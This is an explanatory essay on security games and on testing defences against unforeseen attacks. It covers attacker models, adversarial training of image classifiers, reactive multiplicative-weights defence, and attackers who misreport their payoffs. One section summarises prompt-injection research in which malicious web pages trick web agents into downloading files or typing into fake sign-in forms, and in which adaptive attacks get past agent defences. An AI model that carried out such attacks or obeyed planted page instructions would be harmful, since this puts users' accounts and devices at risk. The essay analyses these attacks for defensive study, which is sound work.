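The threshold is the promised loss, so it falls as the defender gets better at stopping known attacks. With 1.5 units of effort to divide between A and B, the defender could bring the promised loss down to 2.22. A family worth 4, which the attacker would previously have ignored, then becomes the best one to use. The defender is still better off than before, but its loss falls only from 4.44 to 4, not to the promised 2.22.

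The claim can also fail because defences often work on attacks they were not built for. So far, effort against A has done nothing to stop C. Suppose instead that a fraction r of the coverage of A carries over to C. Under the usual split, the loss from C is then 6 × (1 − 5r/9). If r is at least 7/15, or about 47%, this loss is no more than 4.44, and C gives the attacker no advantage even though the defender has never heard of it. If coverage of B carries over at the same rate, and the two amounts add up, r only needs to be about 26%.

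A smaller carry-over still narrows the gap between the actual and attainable loss. If 30% of the coverage of A carries over and none of B's does, the actual loss is 5 and the attainable loss is 4.70. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection carries over in practice, which probably depends on whether the new attack exploits a weakness that the known ones share.

A defence fitted to A alone benefits much less when protection carries over to a new attack. Its promised loss is 0, so the defender will lose more than promised to any attack that the protection doesn't fully carry over to. Even if all of the protection against A carried over to C, the defender would still lose 8 to B.

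The effort of finding C can also keep an attacker away from it. If that effort reduces the attacker's payoff by 2, a single attack from C brings in a net 4, and the attacker will stick with A or B. But the attacker only has to find C once. Each use of C gains 1.56 more than A or B would, so the search is worthwhile by the second attack, or sooner if the attacker can copy C from someone else.

### Attackers who make mistakes

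All of these figures assume an attacker who compares every option correctly and always picks the best. Real attackers misjudge their chances, and some never look beyond the methods they know. A common way to model this is quantal response, in which better attacks are more likely but not certain. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, use its standard form:

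probability of an attack = e^(λ × its expected gain) ÷ the sum of e^(λ × expected gain) over all attacks.

The logit parameter λ sets how sensitive the attacker is to differences in gain. At λ = 0, every attack is equally likely. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing a best response.

Against the usual split, A and B are each worth 4.44 to the attacker and C is worth 6. With λ = 1, the attacker is e^1.56, or about 4.7, times as likely to choose C as A. The attacker therefore chooses C with a probability of about 70%, and the defender's expected loss is 0.70 × 6 + 0.30 × 4.44, or about 5.54.

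| λ | Probability of C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4.96 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 5.26 |
| 1 | 70% | 5.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 5.87 |
| Perfect attacker | 100% | 6 |

The loss is above 4.44 in every row because the defender loses 4.44 to an attack from either A or B, and any chance of an attack from C raises the average. The defender's guarantee therefore fails even against an attacker who picks a family at random.

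Careless attackers weaken the case for planning around C. The defence that covers all three families loses 5.11 to every attacker in the table, because it makes A, B and C equally damaging. The defence that ignores C loses slightly less than that if the attacker chooses C less than about 43% of the time, which happens when λ is below roughly 0.25.

A realistic λ is hard to choose. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) uses data from experiments in which people attacked 8 or 24 targets, with coverage that was optimal against a quantal attacker with λ = 1. But *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If the three families were worth 100, 80 and 60 instead of 10, 8 and 6, the same behaviour would correspond to λ = 0.1. A λ of 1 from one game therefore can't simply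 be carried over to another, and the 70% in this example is only an illustration.

Defenders can estimate λ from past attacks, but attackers can interfere with the estimate. Butler and colleagues study a rational attacker who hides among less careful ones and behaves differently while the defender is collecting data, so that the defender learns the wrong value of λ and chooses a worse defence. Even without this interference, defenders with a log that contains only A and B may learn how carefully attackers choose between those two, but they can't learn how often attackers would choose C.

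### Planning for an imperfect attacker

If attackers make mistakes, a defender could plan for those mistakes from the start. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects a defender whose beliefs about the attacker are wrong. In its game, a defender places decoys on a computer network and an attacker picks one node to attack. The attacker knows the probability of a decoy on each node but not where the decoys are. The study used eight real software vulnerabilities and tested two network sizes, 8 and 16 nodes, with two versions of a standard severity score, which made four games.

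They compared the strong Stackelberg equilibrium with a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the best commitment against a quantal attacker with a given λ. They also tried putting every decoy on the most valuable node, which is similar to fitting a defence to A alone. That placement was the worst choice in all four games. In the 8-node game with the newer score, it gave the defender −106.53, compared with −87.00 for decoys placed at random and −48.94 for the Stackelberg solution.

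In the main test, the defender assumed one of six values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and the attacker had one of the same six. Over four games this gave 144 combinations, and the quantal plan did better than the Stackelberg plan in every one. In the 16-node game with the newer score, the margins were only 0.03 to 0.49 points on losses of about 77.

The quantal plan's advantage came mostly from its assumption about ties, rather than from spreading decoys over more nodes, which Rahman and colleagues had expected to be the reason. In some games the two plans were almost identical. A quantal attacker divides its attacks evenly among equally attractive targets, whereas the Stackelberg solution assumes the attacker will choose the one that is best for the defender. In the 16-node game with the older score, the Stackelberg assumption made the defence look about 17 points better than it was.

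Breaking a tie by shifting the probabilities slightly works only if the attacker notices slight differences. In the version of the A and B game where A is worth only 4 to the attacker, a coverage of 0.34 for A was enough to steer a perfect attacker to B. For a quantal attacker with λ = 1, the two targets' expected payoffs differ by only 0.08, so he still chooses A 48% of the time and the defender loses about 4.58 instead of 2.72. A much larger shift, to a coverage of about 0.44 for A, reduces the loss to 3.97.

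None of this affects the zero-sum example with C, where the defender loses the same amount from every attack that ties for best, and the perfect attacker is also the most dangerous. But in the 8-node decoy game with the newer score, even the best quantal plan lost more to an attacker with λ = 0.5 than the Stackelberg solution was expected to lose to a perfect attacker.

The quantal plan also held up fairly well against attackers who did not follow the quantal formula. Rahman and colleagues fixed a plan for λ = 2 and tested it against 18 attackers, some quantal and some following other rules. It beat the Stackelberg plan against 12, roughly tied against two and lost narrowly against four. Those four always or usually chose a single best response, the behaviour the Stackelberg plan assumes.

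The headline result is harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 settings of the game's parameters, but their average results for the 16-node game with the newer score are −77.25 and −77.44, which differ by about 0.25%. They acknowledge that the absolute margins are modest but say the consistency of the results matters more. They also note that the game has only one round, the attacker doesn't learn, and both networks are built from the same eight vulnerabilities.

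Every attacker in the study chooses from the nodes that the defender planned for, so the tests cover mistakes about how attackers choose but not options missing from the defender's list. A defender who planned for a quantal attacker but listed only A and B would still leave C uncovered, and would lose 6 whenever the attacker used it.

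## Do AI defences trained on known attacks fail against unfamiliar ones?

Researchers can train an AI system against one attack and then test it against others to measure how far the protection carries over to unforeseen attacks. Much of this work uses image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. A small, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make a classifier mistake a dog for something else, even if a person would hardly notice it.

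### Training against a simulated attacker

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it handles them correctly. The designer first decides which changes an attacker may make. The most common rule, called an L∞ limit, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If S(x) is the set of permitted versions of an image x, training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

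min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ],

where y is the correct label and the average runs over the training images. The loss is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse.

The training program works on one small batch of images at a time. An inner search holds the model fixed and looks for the permitted change to each image that does the most damage. An outer step then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that damage. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) gave the inner search 10 steps for most attacks and updated the model using only the attacked images.

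In adversarial training, the defender's commitment is the set of parameters that the developer finally releases, and the inner search is the developer's forecast of the attacker's best response. The simulated attacker responds to each new version of the model, so the defence isn't fitted to a log of old attacks. But the search covers only S(x), the assumed set of attacks, and real attackers can go outside it.

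Even inside S(x), the promised loss isn't guaranteed, because the inner search is approximate and an attacker who searches longer may find a worse change than the training program did. To allow for this, Kang and colleagues tested their models with 200 search steps. The results barely changed when they repeated the tests with 50 steps, so searching beyond 200 would probably have found little more.

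### Stronger, different or adapted attacks

An attacker can get past a trained model in at least three ways. The first is to strengthen a known attack, for example by changing pixels by up to 32 when the training covered changes of up to 8. The second is to switch to a different family of attacks, such as warping the picture instead of altering individual pixels. The third is to study the defence and tailor an attack to it, possibly from a family the defender already knew about. Only a test with a different family shows directly whether a defence is weak against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

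Strong enough attacks defeat even models trained against them. Kang and colleagues recorded the best accuracy that any model trained against L∞ attacks achieved at each attack strength. It was 84.6% when pixels could change by up to 1, 66.9% at 8 and 12.9% at 32. The best model trained against warping reached 22.5% at the highest strength tested. A model that wasn't trained against warping may therefore fail against severe warping because the attack is very strong, not because it is unfamiliar.

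Kang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing six strengths for each attack. The weakest barely affected a model trained against that attack, while the strongest either cut such a model's accuracy below about 25% or produced images that confused people too. Within this range, they picked strengths that made each attack roughly as hard to resist as the L∞ attack. They then gave each model a score:

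100 × the model's total accuracy over the six strengths ÷ the total of the best accuracies that models trained against the attack achieved.

A score near 100 means the model does about as well as if it had trained on the attack, not that it gets nearly every picture right. For L∞ attacks, a score of 89 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 54%.

### What happened to the image classifiers

Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on 100 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, using eight attacks in all. Three of the attacks limit how much the pixels can change. L∞ caps the largest change, L1 the sum of the changes, and L2 the square root of the sum of their squares. The other five warp the picture, alter its compressed JPEG form, or add fog, snow or a textured pattern called Gabor noise.

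The table gives results for models trained against L∞ attacks. The last column is their average score for six attacks they were not trained against: L1 and the five that do not limit pixel changes directly.

| Limit in L∞ training | Accuracy without an attack | Score against L∞ | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
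| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild training helps against all the attacks. Raising the limit beyond about 8 still improves the score against L∞ attacks for a while, but worsens protection against the others. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose a limit of 16 and not notice the weaker protection against other attacks.

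The L∞ models trained at high limits seem to have become too specialised. They also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, but that doesn't explain the decline. A model trained against strong L2 attacks was slightly less accurate still on ordinary pictures, at 68.3%, but averaged 50.5 against the same six attacks. The L∞ model trained at a limit of 32 still did more than twice as well against unfamiliar attacks as the model with no adversarial training.

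These scores roughly show how much protection carries over to other attacks. Training at a limit of 4 raised the L∞ score by 64.8 points and the average for the other attacks by 28.3, or 44% as much. The figure was only 22% at a limit of 32, and 51% for the best L2 model. These values fall on both sides of the roughly 47% that removed C's advantage in the earlier example, although that threshold depended on invented payoffs.

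The assumption that defending against one family of attacks takes effort away from another apparently holds for unrelated attacks, but less so for related ones. A model that Kang and colleagues trained against both L∞ and L2 scored 80.0 and 87.3, close to the 82.6 and 88.5 of two models that each trained against one of them at the same limits. Combining L∞ with warping lowered the scores much more, to 69 and 43, compared with 89 and 91 for specialised models. Training against related attacks also added little protection against others. Adding L∞ to L2 training doubled the computation but raised the best average score against the six other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

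Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much-changed revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023. It used the full ImageNet collection and eight unfamiliar attacks, and reported plain accuracy instead of adjusted scores. The attackers had full access to the models, but the defenders could not use any of the eight attacks in training. The results for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, were:

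| Training | No attack | L∞ attack | Average of eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Against L∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| Against L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |

L∞ training raised accuracy by 38.9 percentage points against the known attack and by 8.4 points against the unfamiliar ones, but lowered it by 21.6 points on ordinary pictures. The 38.9-point gain overstates the defence's strength, because the test allowed pixel changes only half as large as those in training.

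The average of 10.0% is also generous, because it assumes the attacker picks one of the eight attacks at random. An attacker who chose the most damaging one, which overlays coloured polygons, would reduce the model's accuracy to 0.7%. That figure isn't adjusted for difficulty as the earlier ones were, though, so the attack may simply be hard for any model.

It can also be hard to predict how protection will carry over to other attacks. The L2 and L∞ models did about equally well against L∞ attacks, but after an attack on the pictures' JPEG form, the L2 model got 39.7% right and the L∞ model only 6.9%.

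More recent results are better, at least for closely related attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests purification, in which a generative model cleans up an image before the classifier sees it. One such method, ADBM, was tuned on L∞ attacks but kept 49.6% accuracy against L1 attacks and 63.3% against L2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. DiffPure, an older method without that tuning, kept 44.3% and 60.8%. Tuning on L∞ therefore doesn't seem to have made purification worse against the other two, although the methods may differ in other ways. These figures don't measure performance against warping or snow. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) still treats protection against unknown attacks as a separate problem from protection against several known ones, and studies how to update models when new attacks appear.

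### Language models that use the web

Attacks on language models are harder to sort into families than attacks on image models, because there is no simple equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attackers got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. We can't tell from such results whether a defence failed because that family of attack was unfamiliar or because the attacker tailored the attack to the defence.

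In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide figures that help to separate the two. A web agent is a model that clicks and types on websites for a user, and a malicious page can try to trick it into downloading a file or typing into a fake sign-in form. They tested the same defences on an older set of pages that stated the harmful instruction openly, and on new pages that looked like ordinary website notices. An automated attacker then revised the new pages in response to each defence, with at most 10 trials per page.

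The table gives attack success rates for agents that see only screenshots. WARD-2B is trained to detect malicious pages, and SnapGuard looks for suspicious visual patterns and wording. DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task, and ICD gives the agent a few examples of how to reason about attacks.

| Defence | Older pages | New pages, fixed | New pages, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
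| WARD-2B | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

WARD-2B stopped every attack from the older pages but almost none from the new ones, even though nobody had adapted the new pages to it. Adapting them raised the attack success rate by only 4.6 percentage points. The rate rose by similar amounts, 3.9 and 4.9 points, for two detectors that had raised no alarms on the unadapted pages. The adapted pages were therefore probably just more persuasive to the agent, and WARD-2B was already stopping too few attacks for adaptation to weaken it much.

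SnapGuard shows the opposite pattern, performing fairly well on the unfamiliar pages and failing mainly when the attacker adapted to it. DeAction and ICD became less effective at both stages. A single figure for success under adaptive attack would not show these differences.

The first two columns are not perfectly comparable. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the agent's first click on the 52 older download pages, whereas the new tests followed the agent for up to 12 steps and included other goals. But these differences are unlikely to explain WARD-2B's jump from 0% to 91.5%, because the rate without a defence rose by only about nine points.

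They do not say whether WARD-2B trained on the older pages. Its developers probably had similar attacks in mind, since several of them also helped create the older test. Retraining WARD-2B on the new pages cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to 0%, but raised the false-alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9%.

### Defences that held up

Some defences survive adaptation much better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns that can, for example, hide the person carrying them from a system that looks for pedestrians. The study used 13 attack methods and 11 detection systems. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a system finds people and falls when it makes false detections. Under patches aimed at hiding people,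 the average score was 30.7 without a defence and 76.5 with the best one, NutNet.

Attackers who knew how the defences worked easily got past SAC and LGS, but PAD, Zmask and Jedi held up relatively well. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detection system, and Jedi looks for image regions with a lot of irregular detail. Zheng and colleagues argue that these are general properties of effective patches, so an attacker who removes them to avoid detection also weakens the patch. If they are right, such a defence can protect against patches that its designer has never seen.

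PAD's success is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to a complex component that makes it hard for attackers to use gradients, the calculations used to find which small changes will do the most damage. But Kaufmann and colleagues required defenders to let attackers compute gradients because earlier work had found that hiding them was ineffective. PAD may have succeeded only because the test used an attack that depended on gradients. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image and, in trials with real printed patches, sometimes mistook people for patches.

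A defence can hold up against adapted attacks and still protect poorly. Zmask and Jedi averaged only 56.7 and 58.9 against unadapted patches, well below the best defences, and Zmask's lowest score was 6.4.

Zheng and colleagues also retrained three defences on a large and varied collection of patches, then tested them on two types that the collection left out. Against one of these, AdvCloak, SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3, almost as high as its scores on the types included in the retraining. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. Protection learned from the same examples can therefore carry over almost fully or hardly at all, depending on the defence. AdvCloak may not count as a new family, however, since it is still a patch that hides a person.

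Some defences barely changed the result against patches designed to look natural, but this isn't clear evidence that they fail against unfamiliar attacks, because these patches did less damage to begin with. With no defence, two types of natural-looking patch left scores of 73.5 and 71.2, compared with 34 to 44 for three less natural types. With each of the six defences in this comparison, one of the less natural patches still did the most damage, so an attacker who cared only about hiding would have no reason to switch to natural-looking ones.

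### How the choice of tests affects the results

Testing a defence with many attacks from the same family can make it look better than it is. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that researchers often measure robustness badly, and repeats earlier advice to use adaptive and varied attacks and to check that each has run long enough. Its own tests used AutoAttack, a popular package of four attacks that search in different ways, but kept all four within an L∞ limit. Such tests can therefore estimate the promised loss well but leave the actual loss unknown.

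Tests of unfamiliar attacks may have the opposite bias. Kaufmann and colleagues chose their eight main attacks partly because they were effective, so the average accuracy against them is a poor guide to how often a randomly chosen new attack would work. This selection matters less for the worst case, since a real attacker would also look for effective methods. Some of the attacks may still be impractical outside the laboratory, or take more effort to find than they are worth.

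A weak defence can also make adaptation look more powerful than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time on average against ten defences for agents that see only screenshots. But seven of the ten had already let through at least 91.5% of the fixed attacks, about the same as no defence, so the adaptive attacks' success against those seven shows little about how defences fail. The average over all ten was 78.2% before adaptation, so adaptation added about 14 points, mostly against SnapGuard, DeAction and ICD.

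The choice of model also matters. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-V2, a larger and newer classifier with no adversarial training, got 0% of pictures right under the L∞ attack but an average of 19.2% under the eight unfamiliar ones. The ResNet-50 trained against L∞ averaged 10.0% on those eight. General improvements in a model can therefore help more against unfamiliar attacks than training an older model against a known attack. But even DINOv2, the best model in the comparison, got about 72% of the attacked pictures wrong.

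## What happens if the defender responds to each attack after it occurs?

A defender who can't predict the next attack can wait for it and then repair the weakness it exploited, which is called a reactive defence. For example, developers do this when they retrain a filter on each new jailbreak.

Suppose the game with A, B and C lasts for many rounds. Each round works as before, except that the defender sees afterwards which family the attacker used and can move effort freely before the next round.

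### Chasing the last attack

The simplest reactive defender puts all its effort into stopping the last attack it saw. If that attack came from A, the attacker now uses B and the defender loses 8. The defender then moves everything to B, so the attacker goes back to A and the defender loses 10. The average loss is 9, compared with 5.11 for the best fixed split. A defender with no defence would lose 10, and one who always protected A completely would lose 8.

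Considering more past attacks does not solve this by itself. Suppose the defender reviews the whole log and puts all the effort where it would have prevented the most damage so far, a rule known as follow the leader. The attacker can still use B whenever the defender guards against A, and A whenever the defender guards against B. The total damage from each family stays roughly equal, with five attacks from B for every four from A, and the average loss is 8.89.

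Hartline (2026) proves in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the problem affects every deterministic rule that picks a single option per round. The opponent can predict which option the rule will pick, then make that option worthless and all the others valuable. A learner therefore has to randomise or, if effort is divisible, as it is here, split it between options.

### Regret and multiplicative weights

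Regret measures how much a defender loses by not knowing the attacks in advance. It is the defender's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed defence chosen in hindsight:

regret = total loss over all rounds − the smallest total loss that any single fixed defence would have had against the same attacks.

Over 100 rounds, a defender who always guards against the last attack loses 900. A defender who protected A completely would have lost only 400 to the same attacks, because half of them came from A. The regret is therefore 500.

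The multiplicative-weights method keeps regret much lower. It works as follows:

1. Give each family a weight of 1.
2. Divide the effort in proportion to the weights.
3. After an attack, multiply the weight of the family it came from by e^(η × v/10), where v is the loss from an unprotected attack (10, 8 or 6).
4. Go back to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the defender reacts. For three families and 100 rounds, the usual choice is √(8 ln 3 ÷ 100), or about 0.30. An attack from A then multiplies A's weight by 1.35, and an attack from B multiplies B's by 1.27. If the attacker always picks the most damaging family, the first six rounds go like this:

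| Round | Effort on A | Effort on B | Effort on C | Attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | A | 6.67 |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | A | 5.98 |
| 3 | 47% | 26% | 26% | B | 5.90 |
| 4 | 44% | 31% | 25% | A | 5.56 |
| 5 | 52% | 27% | 21% | B | 5.84 |
| 6 | 48% | 32% | 20% | B | 5.45 |

The defender's effort is already close to the best fixed split of 49%, 36% and 15%, although the method never solves the game. C's share keeps falling until C becomes worth using for the attacker, and attacks from C then raise it again.

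*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) gives the standard bound on the method's regret. With k options, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret is at most √(T ln k ÷ 2). For three families and 100 rounds, this is 7.41. Losses in the example go up to 10, so the bound becomes 74.1, or 0.74 per round. The best fixed defence in hindsight loses at most 5.11 per round, because the 49/36/15 split loses no more than that to any attack. The defender's average loss is therefore at most about 5.85 (5.11 + 0.74).

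This limit holds even if the attacker knows the method and sees every split before attacking. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) proves guarantees of this kind for any opponent and uses them to give a new proof of the minimax theorem.

The guarantee is weak in short games and improves as the number of rounds grows. With three families, the average loss is at most 7.45 after 10 rounds and 5.34 after 1,000, provided the defender sets η for the number of rounds played. The number of families matters less. With 30 families, the regret allowance over 100 rounds would be 1.30 per round, less than twice the allowance with three.

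Hartline notes that a low learning rate makes the learner slow to recognise good options, while a high one makes it sensitive to an opponent who keeps switching. At very high rates, the method becomes follow the leader. Gravin and colleagues found that the most damaging opponent in a long game exploits both weaknesses, switching between options for most of the game and then sticking to one at the end.

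### A reactive defender who does not know the weaknesses

In the example, the defender knew from the start that A, B and C existed. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) removed that assumption in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. They wanted to challenge the conventional view that looking for weaknesses in advance is always better than reacting to attacks.

Their model represents a computer system as an attack graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as the attacker controlling the web server, and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph, and the attacker collects a reward at each point along it. The defender has a fixed budget B to divide among the edges. Spending d on an edge raises the attacker's cost of using it by d ÷ w, where w is the edge's "attack surface", a measure of how hard it is to defend. The attacker's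 profit is the total reward minus the total cost.

Barth and colleagues assume that no budget can close an edge completely. They justify this by taking the viewpoint of a security manager, who decides, for instance, how many people should work on web applications rather than whether to patch a particular bug.

In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker, who knows exactly how the defender divided it, chooses a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are. The defender doesn't know the rewards and can't see an edge until an attack uses it. The attacker doesn't have to be rational.

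The defence is a version of multiplicative weights. It starts with no budget on any edge, and gives each edge a weight once an attack has used it:

weight = (1/β)^(number of uses ÷ w),

where β is between 0 and 1. The defender divides the budget in proportion to these weights. Edges with a small attack surface gain weight faster, because money spent there raises the attacker's costs more. As the rounds go by, β moves closer to 1, so each new attack shifts less of the budget.

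Barth and colleagues compare this with the best fixed proactive defence, which has the same budget and is chosen with complete knowledge of the system. They prove that the attacker's average profit exceeds the profit against that defence by at most

B × √(ln E ÷ 2T) + B × (ln E + m) ÷ T,

where E is the number of edges, T is the number of rounds and m is the average of 1/w over all edges. Both terms shrink towards zero as T grows.

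The game with A, B and C fits this model if each family is a separate edge from the starting point and the attacker's "cost" is the damage that the effort prevents. If the defender starts out knowing of none of the three families, the theorem limits the average loss over 100 rounds to about 6.04. That is only 0.19 more than the earlier limit, and more than half of the difference arises because the theorem uses a looser bound.

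Not knowing about an edge adds little to the defender's loss, because a learner who knew about every edge would not have protected the unused ones much either. It would have started with equal shares and then moved budget away from any edge that attackers left alone. A defender who doesn't know about an edge therefore lacks, at most, the protection of an equal share of the budget when that edge is first attacked. For the three families, the extra loss is at most 10/3 + 8/3 + 6/3 = 8 over the whole game, or 0.08 per round.

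A reactive defence can also do better than a proactive one based on wrong guesses. A defender who planned for C when nobody could use it lost 5.11 instead of 4.44, but Barth and colleagues' defender spends nothing on C until an attack reveals it. They also describe a system with many equally exposed targets, only one of which is valuable. A proactive defender who doesn't know which target is valuable must divide the budget equally, while a reactive defender learns this from the attacks. The bound still holds with several attackers who have different aims, because it applies to any sequence of attacks.

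Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return, meaning total reward divided by total cost, but the guarantee can take a very long time to apply. With three edges leading from the start, each with an attack surface of 1, the theorem requires about 3,300 rounds to keep the return within twice what the best fixed defence would allow, and about 100,000 rounds to keep it within 10%. The method may get there sooner, but no method can avoid some delay. If the attacker picks between two identical edges at random, past attacks don't help predict the next one. Even so, one edge will usually have been attacked more often by the end, and a defender with hindsight would have put the whole budget there.

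They advise security managers not to overreact to the most recent attack, and to consider all past attacks while discounting older ones exponentially. The theorem does not cover this discounting, since their rule gives an attack from the first round the same weight as one from the last.

### What a low average loss can hide

The defender has no protection against the first use of a new attack family. If C first appears in round 50, the defender loses the full 6 in that round, and the bound only averages that loss over the whole game.

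This matters most when attackers keep finding new families. Suppose there are 100 families, each worth 10, and the attacker uses each of them once in 100 rounds. A reactive defender covers only families it has already seen, so every attack succeeds and it loses 1,000. The best fixed defence would have spread its one unit of effort over all 100 families and lost 990. The reactive defender's regret is therefore only 10, or 0.1 per round. Low regret means that the defender did nearly as well as the best fixed defence, but both may still have lost heavily.

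An average can also hide one loss that the defender can't survive. A company that loses nothing for 99 rounds and 500 in the last has an average loss of 5, which is lower than 5.11, but it may no longer exist. The regret bound also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a single attack could cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the allowance for three families over 100 rounds would rise from 0.74 to 74 per round. Barth and colleagues accept that their approach is unsuited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned.

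Research on learning algorithms has the same difficulty. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most regret guarantees assume a learner can recover from every mistake. They instead treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these chances together. A 99% chance in each round is a high average, but it gives only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds. They find that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the learner can gradually ask less often.

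*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) criticises guarantees that only require a learner to do as well as possible from its current position. A learner with no good options left would count as successful by that standard, because nothing it does can make a difference.

The defender must also notice attacks. If monitoring picks up attacks from A and B but misses those from C, the defender will never move effort to C and will lose 6 each time an attacker uses it. Attacks on a language model can be missed in this way because someone who gets a dangerous answer has little reason to report it.

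Finally, the bounds assume that the defender can reallocate effort without penalty before the next attack. Barth and colleagues give the example of moving staff from firewall rules to database controls. Retraining a model takes much longer than sending another prompt, so an attacker may succeed many times before the model is repaired, and speeding up repairs has drawbacks. The examples here also assume that a repair protects against the whole family of attacks, but real repairs may not.

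### Misleading a defender who learns what the attacker wants

The methods described so far do not require the defender to know what attackers want, but a defender who does know can sometimes do better. In the A and B game, knowing that A was worth only 4 to the attacker reduced the defender's loss from 4.44 to 2.67.

A defender could try to learn the attacker's payoffs by committing to a series of trial defences and observing the response to each. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can exploit this by responding as though they had different payoffs.

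In one example, a single guard protects two targets, and a successful attack on either costs the defender 1. The first target is worth 3 to the attacker and the second is worth 1. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard the first target three-quarters of the time. Attacking either target then gains the attacker 0.75 on average. The attacker breaks the tie by attacking the first, so the defender loses 0.25 on average.

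Now suppose the attacker behaves as though both targets were worth 1. The defender learns to guard each half the time, and the attacker still attacks the first. This doubles the attacker's gain to 1.5 and the defender's loss to 0.5. The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could behave the same way.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always lie optimally by leading the defender to play a maximin strategy, the defence with the best worst case. If that strategy gives every target a coverage strictly between 0 and 1, every optimal lie leads to it, and one such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum. The defender then gains nothing from learning, because it can work out a maximin strategy without any information about the attacker.

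A defender can always use the maximin strategy, so no lie will persuade it to accept a result that looks worse. This sets a minimum coverage for whichever target the attacker attacks. The maximin strategy gives every target only its minimum coverage at the same time, and leaves targets that need no protection uncovered, so the attacker can choose whichever target it actually prefers.

In the A and B game, the maximin strategy is the 5/9 and 4/9 split. An attacker for whom A is worth 4 can pretend it is worth 10, wait for the defender to settle on that split, and attack B. The attacker then gains 4.44 instead of 2.67, and the defender loses the same amount.

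Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, found that an attacker who doesn't initially know the defender's payoffs can learn the best lie by pretending to have different payoffs and observing how the defender responds. The number of tests needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their method assumes that the defender treats each test as a new opponent, which is plausible for an online service where one person can open many accounts.

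### Making honesty pay

As a countermeasure, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy that specifies what it will do after learning each possible set of payoffs. Attackers then choose which payoffs to pretend to have with this policy in mind.

In the guard example, the policy could reduce the second target's coverage from 0.50 to 0.49 whenever the defender learns that an even split is best. An attacker who claims to value the targets equally would then have to attack the second one to keep up the pretence. The attacker would gain 0.51 by doing so, less than the 0.75 they would gain by being honest.

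They score a policy by dividing the defender's payoff by what it would have been against an honest attacker, and taking the lowest such ratio over all attacker types. For a finite list of types, they give an efficient method for finding the best policy, and the policy it finds always makes honesty the attacker's best choice. When the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a simpler rule that makes the outcome of ties partly random, so that a liar can't count on attacking the preferred target.

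Gan and colleagues tested these policies on randomly generated games. When the attacker types were random, ignoring manipulation usually did the defender little harm, probably because few of the types were worth imitating. When they added a zero-sum type to every list, a defender who ignored manipulation did much worse than one who used the best policy. However, no policy can improve on the maximin result against an attacker who really is zero-sum.

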